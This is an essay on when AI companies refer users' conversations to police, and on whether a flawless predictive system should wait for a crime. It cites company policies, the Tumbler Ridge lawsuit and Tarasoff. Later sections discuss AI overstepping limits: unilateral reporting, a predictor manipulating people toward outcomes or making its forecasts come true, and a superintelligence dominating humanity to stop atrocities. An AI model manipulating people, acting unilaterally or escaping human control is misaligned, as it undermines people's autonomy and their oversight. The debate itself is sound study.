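These rules were written for governments and sellers of forecasting systems, and they don't tell an AI company when to report what a user has typed. American law on stored communications lets providers disclose messages in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, but does not require it. Whether that law covers chatbots is unsettled. The companies have mostly set their own thresholds for reporting.

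In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that it "may refer" a case to the police if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It would not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for people's privacy. By April 2026, OpenAI had made its wording firmer, promising to notify the police when conversations indicated "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

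Before that happens, a trained reviewer reads the flagged conversation alongside the surrounding messages and the user's earlier behaviour. If the reviewer sees signs of serious harm, colleagues investigate further and rate the risk against unpublished criteria. Mental health specialists help with difficult cases. The user doesn't need to have mentioned a target, a weapon or a date, as O'Leary had told the Canadian government.

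Since May 2026, OpenAI has also let adults name a trusted contact whom it may alert if they seem at risk of harming themselves. A person reviews the case first, and the company does not share the conversation with the contact. The user has agreed to this in advance, much as Hale might ask his brother to keep his car keys.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic publishes a "constitution" describing the character and behaviour it wants its AI model, Claude, to have. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude not to assume bad intent on thin evidence. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that if a user asks which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed, Claude should assume the user wants to avoid an accident and answer the question.

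The constitution suggests that Claude can imagine a thousand people sending the same message and ask which answer would be best for all of them. Most people who ask about household chemicals are curious or careful, and the information is easy to find. But Claude should refuse to help with a biological weapon even if only one in a million people asking would misuse the help. This judgment rests on statistics, but a mistaken refusal harms the user much less than a mistaken arrest would. Claude also takes the user's own words into account, and may refuse a request it would normally help with if he says he wants to hurt someone.

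Anthropic is more cautious about Claude acting on its own initiative. It distinguishes between Claude avoiding harm it would cause itself and Claude stepping in unasked to prevent other harm, and it wants many limits on the second. For now, it wants Claude to all but rule out reporting human misconduct to outsiders without authorization, because it doubts that Claude's judgment is good enough and mistakes could be serious. If Hale described his plan to Claude, Claude could refuse to help and try to talk him out of it, but it should not decide by itself to contact the police.

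People at Anthropic can decide to report a user to the authorities. In September 2026 a woman in Lee County, Florida, wrote to Claude that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office, and the next day she allegedly mentioned a new gun. Monitoring software flagged the conversation, human reviewers read it, and the company told the authorities, who arrested her. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* says she described the conversation as a diary. She is charged with making a written threat of a mass shooting or terrorism. Florida's statute covers threats sent in a way that allows another person to view them, and a court may have to decide whether a message to a chatbot qualifies because the company's staff can read it.

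In August, a user in San Francisco threatened Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a Claude chat and said he had bought a rifle. Anthropic notified the police, who neither arrested nor charged him. A referral doesn't always lead to prosecution, but the user may never learn why officers took an interest in him.

### Published rules at six companies

*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 public documents from six American companies. The table gives its main findings about when each company may pass on a conversation that no government has asked for.

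| Company | Grounds for passing on a conversation | Only if the risk is imminent? | Must a person decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Planned violence against others | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Danger of death or serious injury, and crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | No | No statement |
| Meta | Seven kinds of situation, including emergencies and fraud | No | No statement |
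| Anthropic | Serious harm to a person or to property | No | No statement |
| Google and xAI | Harm to safety, rights or property | No | No statement |

OpenAI's row treats its April statement as the governing rule, but its privacy policy, updated in September, still allows the company to share data with governments to protect its own rights or property. A company's practice may also be stricter than its documents. For example, the Florida arrest report describes human review at Anthropic, although the company's published policies don't require it.

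Cheon and colleagues found that none of the six companies listed the facts that would lead to a referral or promised to tell users about one afterwards. This would count against them under Jorgensen's standard for fair prediction, which is that people should be able to anticipate which facts officials will use.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

A shooting in British Columbia in February 2026 made these thresholds a subject of public dispute. The 18-year-old attacker killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an education assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 but had not told the police because, it said, reviewers had found no credible and imminent planning.

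British Columbia disputes that reading of the conversations. The province and the local school district sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the complaint alleges that the reviewers judged the user a credible risk and recommended a referral, but that the company's leaders declined because the case fell below a "higher threshold". After the ban, she kept using ChatGPT through a second account.

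The complaint also criticises OpenAI's instructions to its models about intent, which told ChatGPT to "assume best intentions" and, the province says, not to ask users what they meant before deciding whether to refuse. Anthropic gives its models similar advice for cases where evidence of bad intent is thin. Both companies extend to users something like Duff's civic trust. The parties in San Francisco disagree about whether the attacker had lost her claim to that trust by June 2025.

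Outsiders can't settle the question, because OpenAI gave the conversations to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting and has refused to show them to the province. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* quotes the lawsuit's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible but uncertain, since the authorities had already dealt with the attacker. But that history might also have made a call more useful, because police could have read the conversations alongside records that OpenAI's reviewers did not have.

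OpenAI cited respect for the user's privacy, and Altman later apologised for not alerting the police. The company's privacy policy at the time allowed it to share data with governments to protect the public, so it could have alerted the police. It says it would do so under its current criteria.

By late September, 37 other lawsuits over the shooting had been filed in the United States, and OpenAI had not answered the province's complaint. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code so that AI companies can be held responsible for crimes arising from their products. In July the RCMP were still investigating and had not ruled out charges, and a coroner's inquest was still to come, according to Western Standard's *BC NDP government retains counsel to pursue legal action against OpenAI*.

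The province's negligence claim is close to the complaint Ames might make, that the officer knew enough to act but didn't. Courts have long said that some therapists owe strangers a duty to act when they know enough, but no court has yet decided whether an AI company does.

### A therapist's duty to protect

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. Officers questioned Poddar, decided he was rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later he killed her.

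In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person if they find, or by the standards of their profession should have found, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to that person. Depending on the case, they might warn the person, call the police or take some other step. The court accepted that therapists can't predict violence reliably, but thought the lives that warnings might save justified some unnecessary ones. A later California statute limits therapists' liability to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

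Like a therapist, an AI company hears things that people would not say in public. The legal scholar Anat Lior has proposed a narrow duty for AI companies, modeled on *Tarasoff* and decided case by case. However, a therapist knows her patient, can ask him what he meant, and can see him again next week, while a company's reviewer usually has only the text and may be unable to tell a threat from a story. The company also screens far more people than any therapist sees, so it will raise many more false alarms.

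*Tarasoff* also shows the limits of a referral. The psychologist told the police, but they released Poddar, and Tarasoff was as exposed as before. The companies' rules concentrate on notifying the authorities, while the court was concerned with protecting the victim. If the officer visits Hale and he promises to leave Ames alone, somebody still has to consider warning her.

### A lower or a higher threshold

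The best argument for a lower threshold is that the police can check what a company can't. When OpenAI reported Darren Zhou, its reviewers knew what he had written about his former girlfriend. Deputies could visit her, and they learned that he had kept contacting her from new numbers after she blocked him, according to IBTimes UK's *'If I Can't Have Her, Nobody Can'*. Zhou had also claimed in his messages to own guns, but his lawyer later said that he had none. If reviewers had waited for proof of a weapon, they might never have reported him, even though the stalking was real.

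Requiring imminence can also exclude someone who describes an attack in detail months before choosing a date, and once the company bans him, it may learn nothing more about his plans. Cheon and colleagues would normally require both an imminent risk and an identifiable target, but they allow an exception when someone has, for example, bought a gun for an attack without setting a date. A human reviewer would have to confirm from the conversation that the user intended the attack and could realistically carry it out. Without reading the conversations, we can't tell whether this rule would have covered Tumbler Ridge.

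Those who favour a higher threshold can point out that a false report may do serious harm. Officers may arrive armed and frightened, or search a house because of a passage from someone's novel. A simple calculation shows how much depends on what they do next. Let p be the chance that a user will attack someone if nobody reports him, s the chance that a report would stop the attack, V the harm of the attack and C the harm of a needless report. Reporting him prevents more expected harm than it causes when

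p × s × V > (1 − p) × C, so p > C / (C + sV).

Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless but polite police visit, and a report would stop one attack in four. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 250), or about 0.4 per cent. If the police usually respond with a raid and an arrest, and that is 25 times as bad as a visit, the threshold rises to 25 / (25 + 250), or about 9 per cent. The figures are invented, and a critic who cares about respect or desert won't accept that enough benefit to Ames can justify any treatment of Hale. But the example shows why a company can't choose a sensible threshold without knowing how the police will treat the people it reports.

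The formula also leaves out people who never get reported because they stop talking. Researchers found that fewer people read Wikipedia articles on sensitive topics after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the American government in 2013. Some patients hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians because they fear coercive treatment. A man frightened by his own anger might likewise say nothing to a chatbot if he thinks the police will read the conversation, and lose a chance to be talked out of violence.

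Therapists raised the same worry about *Tarasoff*. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that adopted duties to warn at different times, and estimated that mandatory duties increased homicides by about 5 per cent. Other changes in those states could explain some of the increase, and a chatbot may help a violent man much less than a therapist would. Still, the estimate gives reason to doubt that more reporting always saves lives.

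Separating rescue from punishment could reduce the deterrent to seeking help. Cheon and colleagues suggest requiring a judge's approval before a referred conversation can be used to punish the user for the conversation itself. Prosecutors could still use it in the ordinary way as evidence of other crimes. Under this rule, the stalking charge in Zhou's case could have gone ahead, but in Lee County a judge would first have asked whether the woman had done anything beyond writing the messages. Only legislators and courts can create such a rule, because a company loses control of a conversation after handing it over.

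A lower threshold is therefore easiest to defend where police respond with a conversation and the law restricts how prosecutors may use the messages. Even then, reviewers should base a referral on what the user has written. If Hale has told a chatbot that he will attack Ames this week, reviewers have an identifiable victim, a date and a statement that police can ask him to explain. If software has only inferred the date from his purchases, reviewers would be sending police a forecast about him, and he may not know what he said to prompt the visit.

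## Whether these norms depend on human limits

A company that refers users to the police has to allow for reviewers who misread conversations and officers who overreact. If mistakes like these are the only reason to wait until someone acts, a system that didn't make them would have no reason to wait. This argument from human limits has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People wait for an act before they punish or restrain someone because they cannot reliably foresee the act or stop it.
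2. A far more capable system could do both.
3. A rule does not bind an agent if the reason for the rule does not apply to that agent.
4. So the rule of waiting does not bind such a system.

New's suggestion that only ignorance keeps courts from punishing in advance is a version of the first premise. No existing system comes close to satisfying the second, but the argument is about what would follow if one did.

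The third premise has exceptions. Suppose a driver with perfect eyesight reaches a red light at an empty junction. The light is there to prevent collisions, and she can see that she won't cause one. She still has to stop, because if drivers could exempt themselves, careless drivers would do so too. Likewise, a system's abilities would be a poor reason to exempt it unless other people could confirm them.

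Most of the dispute is about the first premise, because a guard against mistakes is only one explanation of why people wait.

### Error, desert and power

If waiting for the act only guards against error, a reliable enough prediction removes the reason to wait, just as a surgeon need not wait for a biopsy once a scan is equally reliable. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, describe ethical theories as efficient strategies for agents with limited time, information and computing power. They use "moral regret" for a strategy's expected loss compared with an ideal agent that has no limits. On this approach, "wait for the act" could be a good shortcut for a police officer, but a more capable agent could improve on it.

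However, their ideal already makes an assumption about what matters. They define the value of a course of action as

M = U(0) + γU(1) + γ²U(2) + …

where U(t) is total welfare at time t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later welfare less weight. The value depends only on the states of the world that the action leads to. Desert and respect can affect it only if being wronged counts as part of a person's state. Kanwal and colleagues say they are not arguing for any particular values, so their framework can't show that waiting is only a shortcut.

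Another explanation is that waiting is part of what desert and respect are. Even if the organisers of a race are certain who will win, they can't make her the winner before she has run. Similarly, perhaps nobody can deserve punishment for an attack before carrying it out, and perhaps respecting Hale means letting him make his own decision.

Or the rule may exist to check the power of those who judge. The philosopher Philip Pettit and other republican theorists define freedom as the absence of domination. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) quotes Pettit's definition: one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary in this sense if its holder doesn't have to consider the interests or opinions of those affected. This is why Pettit considers a slave unfree even under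 a kind master.

According to *Digital Domination* (2025), "antipower" protects people from domination by letting them exercise power in return over those who govern them. The rule of waiting gives Hale a little antipower, because the police can't lock him up unless he commits a crime, and he controls whether he does.

### A predictor that makes no errors

To separate these explanations, suppose a city installs a predictor whose forecasts are never wrong. It flags Hale only if he would attack Ames without intervention, and the police detain everyone it flags until the danger has passed. Nobody can appeal a detention or switch off the predictor.

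If the forecast is correct, the complaint that Hale may be harmless no longer applies, but moral questions can remain. Even if the predictor foresees that Hale will hit Ames, someone must still judge whether he would be defending himself. Someone must also decide which wrongs are serious enough to prevent. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, thinks it would be clearly right to stop a parent burning a child with a cigarette, but wrong to stop one scolding a child slightly too harshly. He expects a highly intelligent machine to see the borderline between such cases more clearly than people do. That would require good moral judgment as well as accurate forecasts.

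The objections from desert and respect remain. Hale still hasn't attacked anybody, and the police have locked him up without asking him what he means to do.

Domination also remains a concern. Political theorists have long debated "guardianship", or rule by those who know best. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026) explains that Robert Dahl opposed it because no identifiable group had the knowledge and virtue it would require. A machine might have the knowledge, so Dahl's objection may depend on human failings. David Estlund's objection doesn't depend on them, because he rejects any inference from someone's superior knowledge to her right to give orders, which he calls the "expert/boss fallacy".

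Sparrow considers a friendly superintelligence, meaning an AI that is far more intelligent than people in almost every field and is guaranteed never to want to harm humanity. He thinks people would still be unfree, because it could harm them if it wanted to. Only a machine that could not act against their interests would leave them free, and he doubts that anyone could build one. The people of the city are in a similar position, because they could do nothing if the predictor, which now identifies only future attackers, began to identify political opponents.

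Luck replies that the same reasoning would give people reason to wish that God did not exist, since God could also interfere whenever he chose. He thinks people should want as much freedom as is compatible with being stopped when stopping them is right. He imagines a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, preparing to destroy any alien civilization that might develop a superintelligence. A machine that could never act against human interests would not stop this, but one that dominated humanity could.

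This is a good reason to want something that can prevent atrocities. It is a much weaker reason to want a system without appeals, because a court could review the machine's decision after it had stopped an attack. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to hold such power.

### A predictor that answers to the people it governs

Suppose an elected council chooses which crimes the predictor covers and can switch it off. The police must tell Hale why they have detained him, and a court can release him. If these controls work, most of the objection from domination no longer applies.

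Adding a court also separates the concern about error from the concern about power. Suppose the predictor, which is always right, names 100 people in a year, and the court, which can't check the forecasts, releases ten of them on appeal. All ten go on to attack someone. The appeals can't correct any mistakes, so anyone who cared only about mistaken forecasts should want to abolish them. People who would keep them despite the ten additional attacks must value them for some other reason, such as keeping power in check.

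Rost doubts that people could control a system far more intelligent than they are. He argues that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. Citizens must be able to follow their rulers' reasons, recognise arbitrary interference and judge results. He tests a superintelligent authority against six requirements and finds serious failures in four. Better institutions might fix two of these, by limiting what the authority covers and helping the arrangement survive under stress. The other two are that people couldn't understand the authority's reasons and would be permanently less capable than it. Rost thinks these call for new political theory. He adds that the usual checks would weaken together, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee the system. A court can't sensibly overrule a forecast it doesn't understand,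 and the council might not know when to switch the predictor off.

Rost also discusses a less demanding standard from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. On Raz's view, an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. They can judge this from its record without understanding its reasoning. The predictor might meet this standard, since Hale already has reason not to attack Ames, but if the police detain everyone it names, its record shows only that no attacks took place. In an interview, *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026), Véliz complains that people can't argue against decisions based on predictions, because nobody can verify the predictions. The council could ask the predictor for sealed forecasts of choices that nobody will interfere with, then open them after the choices are made.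 That would test its general ability, but not its forecast about Hale.

Even if the residents control the predictor, they could still vote to punish future attackers in advance. If this still seems wrong, neither mistaken forecasts nor unchecked power is enough to explain why. The best remaining explanation is that Hale doesn't deserve punishment for something he hasn't done. Detaining him for a week in decent conditions is harder to condemn here, especially if an officer has tried talking to him first.

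### A predictor that only warns

Finally, suppose the predictor can only send a warning. Hale reads that his messages about Ames have worried people, that help is available and that an attack would lead to prison. Nobody is punishing him, so desert is no longer an issue. The message also gives him reasons and leaves the decision to him, which answers most of the objection from respect.

The earlier objections to watching a whole city, or only Hale's neighbourhood, still apply however mild the response is.

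Large numbers of warnings could also cause trouble. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that existing laws were not designed for machines with superhuman speed, scale and intelligence. AI agents might obey every law and still do serious harm through huge numbers of rapid decisions, each harmless alone. An officer can visit only a few people a day, but a machine could warn half the city. Human limits have therefore made officials unreliable but also protected people from them. The argument from human limits is based only on the unreliability, so it leaves out the possibility that a more capable agent needs stricter rules.

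A warning also seems mild because people can ignore it. It is less clearly mild if the sender knows exactly which words Hale will not ignore.

### Influence that a strong predictor cannot avoid

Suppose the predictor can foresee how Hale will respond to anything it might say.

| What the predictor sends | What Hale will do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Attack Ames on Thursday |
| A warning about prison | Wait a month, then attack her |
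| An offer of counselling | Get drunk and threaten his landlord |
| A suggestion that he call his brother | Talk all evening and give up the plan |

When the predictor selects a message, it also selects what Hale will do. This is true even if it selects silence, which leads to an attack just as predictably. An officer who talks to Hale also influences him, but she can't choose his response because she doesn't know what it will be. A strong predictor is more like Ant in one of Kaiserman's examples, who locks Dec in his dressing room for a day knowing that Dec will punch him for it. Dec throws the punch, but Ant helped bring it about.

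Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, discussed a similar problem in *Free to Optimize* (2009). He imagines an AI that predicts you will earn $999,750. Its goal is for you to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives you $250. On one view, you made 99.975 per cent of the money yourself. On another, your work made no difference to how much you ended up with, because if you had been going to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given you the whole million.

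Let E be the amount you will earn, up to a million dollars. The AI gives you 1,000,000 − E, so your total is

E + (1,000,000 − E) = 1,000,000,

whatever E is. If the AI instead gave you a flat million, your total would be 1,000,000 + E, and every dollar you earned would add a dollar. Yudkowsky's second view implies that the larger gift interferes less with your life.

Someone who holds the first view can object that the AI hands over $250 and leaves, so if you stopped working you would have only $250. The two sides disagree, as people do about Newcomb's problem, over whether to count effects your choice has only because someone predicted it. A commenter on the post suggested asking what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less hard. This test is useful because it is about how the AI's actions vary with yours, so you don't need to know how the AI reasons.

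A predictor that sends Hale whatever will keep him at home resembles the AI that tops up your earnings, since the result is the same however angry he was. A predictor that sends the same warning to everyone who makes a written threat is more like the AI that gives a flat gift, because what happens next depends more on Hale. Yudkowsky thinks people have a reasonable desire "not to be optimized too hard by an outside agent". He suggests that a powerful AI could help by improving the rules people live under and keeping those rules stable and understandable. Courts follow precedent partly so that people can predict the legal consequences of their choices and plan their lives.

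Standard rules reduce the predictor's influence without removing it. A predictor that can send each of a million people any one of ten messages has 10 to the power of 1,000,000 combinations to choose from, but only ten options if everyone must get the same message. It can still pick the message that prevents the most attacks, but it can't choose separately what each person will do.

This would leave Ames at risk, because in the table a standard warning about prison only delays Hale's attack, while a message written for him would save her. The city could allow tailored messages when someone's life is in danger, and require each one to include a notice that the predictor chose it to change the recipient's mind. The predictor would then have to find a message that worked despite the notice.

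Another danger is that a predictor will use its influence to make its forecasts come true. Véliz thinks that getting better at predicting people is usually a bad sign, because it tends to mean that the predictor is creating the behaviour it predicts. She notes that one way to predict where a person will be tomorrow is to jail him. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell similarly warned that social media algorithms rewarded for clicks can learn to make users more predictable. If developers reward the predictor only for accuracy, a message that makes Hale certain to attack could earn it the same reward as one that makes him certain to stay at home.

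### Why copying human judgment may not settle the matter

Developers may not be able to avoid these disputes by training an AI to judge cases as people do, because ordinary cases fit all three explanations of waiting. When police act on a forecast, they may well be wrong, the suspect hasn't done what they predict, and they are using power without having to point to a crime. After a crime and a fair trial, the risk of error is much lower, the act has happened, and the state has had to prove it.

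| | High risk of error | Act not yet done | Power unchecked | Usual judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecast | Yes | Yes | Yes | Wait |
| Crime proved at a fair trial | No | No | No | Punish |
| Predictor without errors | No | Yes | Yes | ? |
| Predictor without errors that answers to the public | No | Yes | No | ? |

Suppose an AI gives these features the weights a, b and c, and adds them up to decide how strong the case for waiting is. From the ordinary cases, it can learn only what a + b + c should be. For a predictor without errors, the strength of the case is b + c, which could be anything from zero to the full total. Real cases vary more than this, since some forecasts are better than others and some officials are more accountable. But no human official is infallible, so the AI would have to extend the pattern far beyond its examples.

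Kanwal and colleagues warn that an AI that imitates human judgments may reproduce human limits. If waiting is only a shortcut, an AI that copied it would let people like Ames suffer needlessly. But waiting may be part of respecting people, in which case an AI that abandoned it would wrong people like Hale.

*Accounting for Context* (2026) suggests that AI systems should have less confidence in moral rules when a situation is new. A rescue robot programmed never to let a human come to harm might stop someone performing an emergency tracheostomy. A strong predictor would also be in a new situation, so perhaps it should be less sure about the rule of waiting. But doubt about the rule isn't evidence that intervening is right. The paper cites the philosopher R. M. Hare's advice to reason from first principles in such cases, but this advice is little help when people disagree about the principles.

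Developers could instead write the answer down. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution for an AI that follows strict moral constraints. It forbids breaking a constraint even to prevent worse violations by others, though it allows exceptions in catastrophes. An AI trained on such a document might behave predictably, but the people who wrote it would have settled the question.

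Perhaps a future AI could work out better principles than its designers gave it. Lu (2026) argues in *Meta-ethics and AI* that an AI could have an ethics of its own if it could derive moral principles, act on them and revise them. Lu compares this with AlphaGo, a program that played Go so well that professionals began to study its moves. But nobody has a way to test an unfamiliar moral principle as winning tests an unfamiliar move in Go.

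The best reply in defense of imitation is that people also judge imaginary cases. Stories such as "The Minority Report", Algy's speeding ticket and the God Machine describe abilities no official has, and an AI can learn from people's judgments about these stories. It might even apply what it learns more consistently than people do. According to *Artificial Persons* (2026), current models can identify the morally relevant features of new cases, and the way a case is described affects their judgments less than it affects those of typical human subjects.

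This reply helps, because many people still object to punishing Algy when they are told that Ben knows he will speed, which is some evidence that the rule does more than guard against error. But readers may go on doubting the forecast even in a story where it is certain. Stories also seldom specify who controls the predictor, so an objection could be about power rather than desert. And philosophers who have studied these cases closely, such as New and Smilansky, disagree about them, so a model's consistent verdicts might only reflect one side of that disagreement.

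Researchers could identify more clearly which features people object to by asking them about cases that differ in only one respect, such as an infallible predictor with and without a court that can overrule it. But the people answering would never have lived under such a predictor, and their sense of fairness would have developed among officials who make mistakes.
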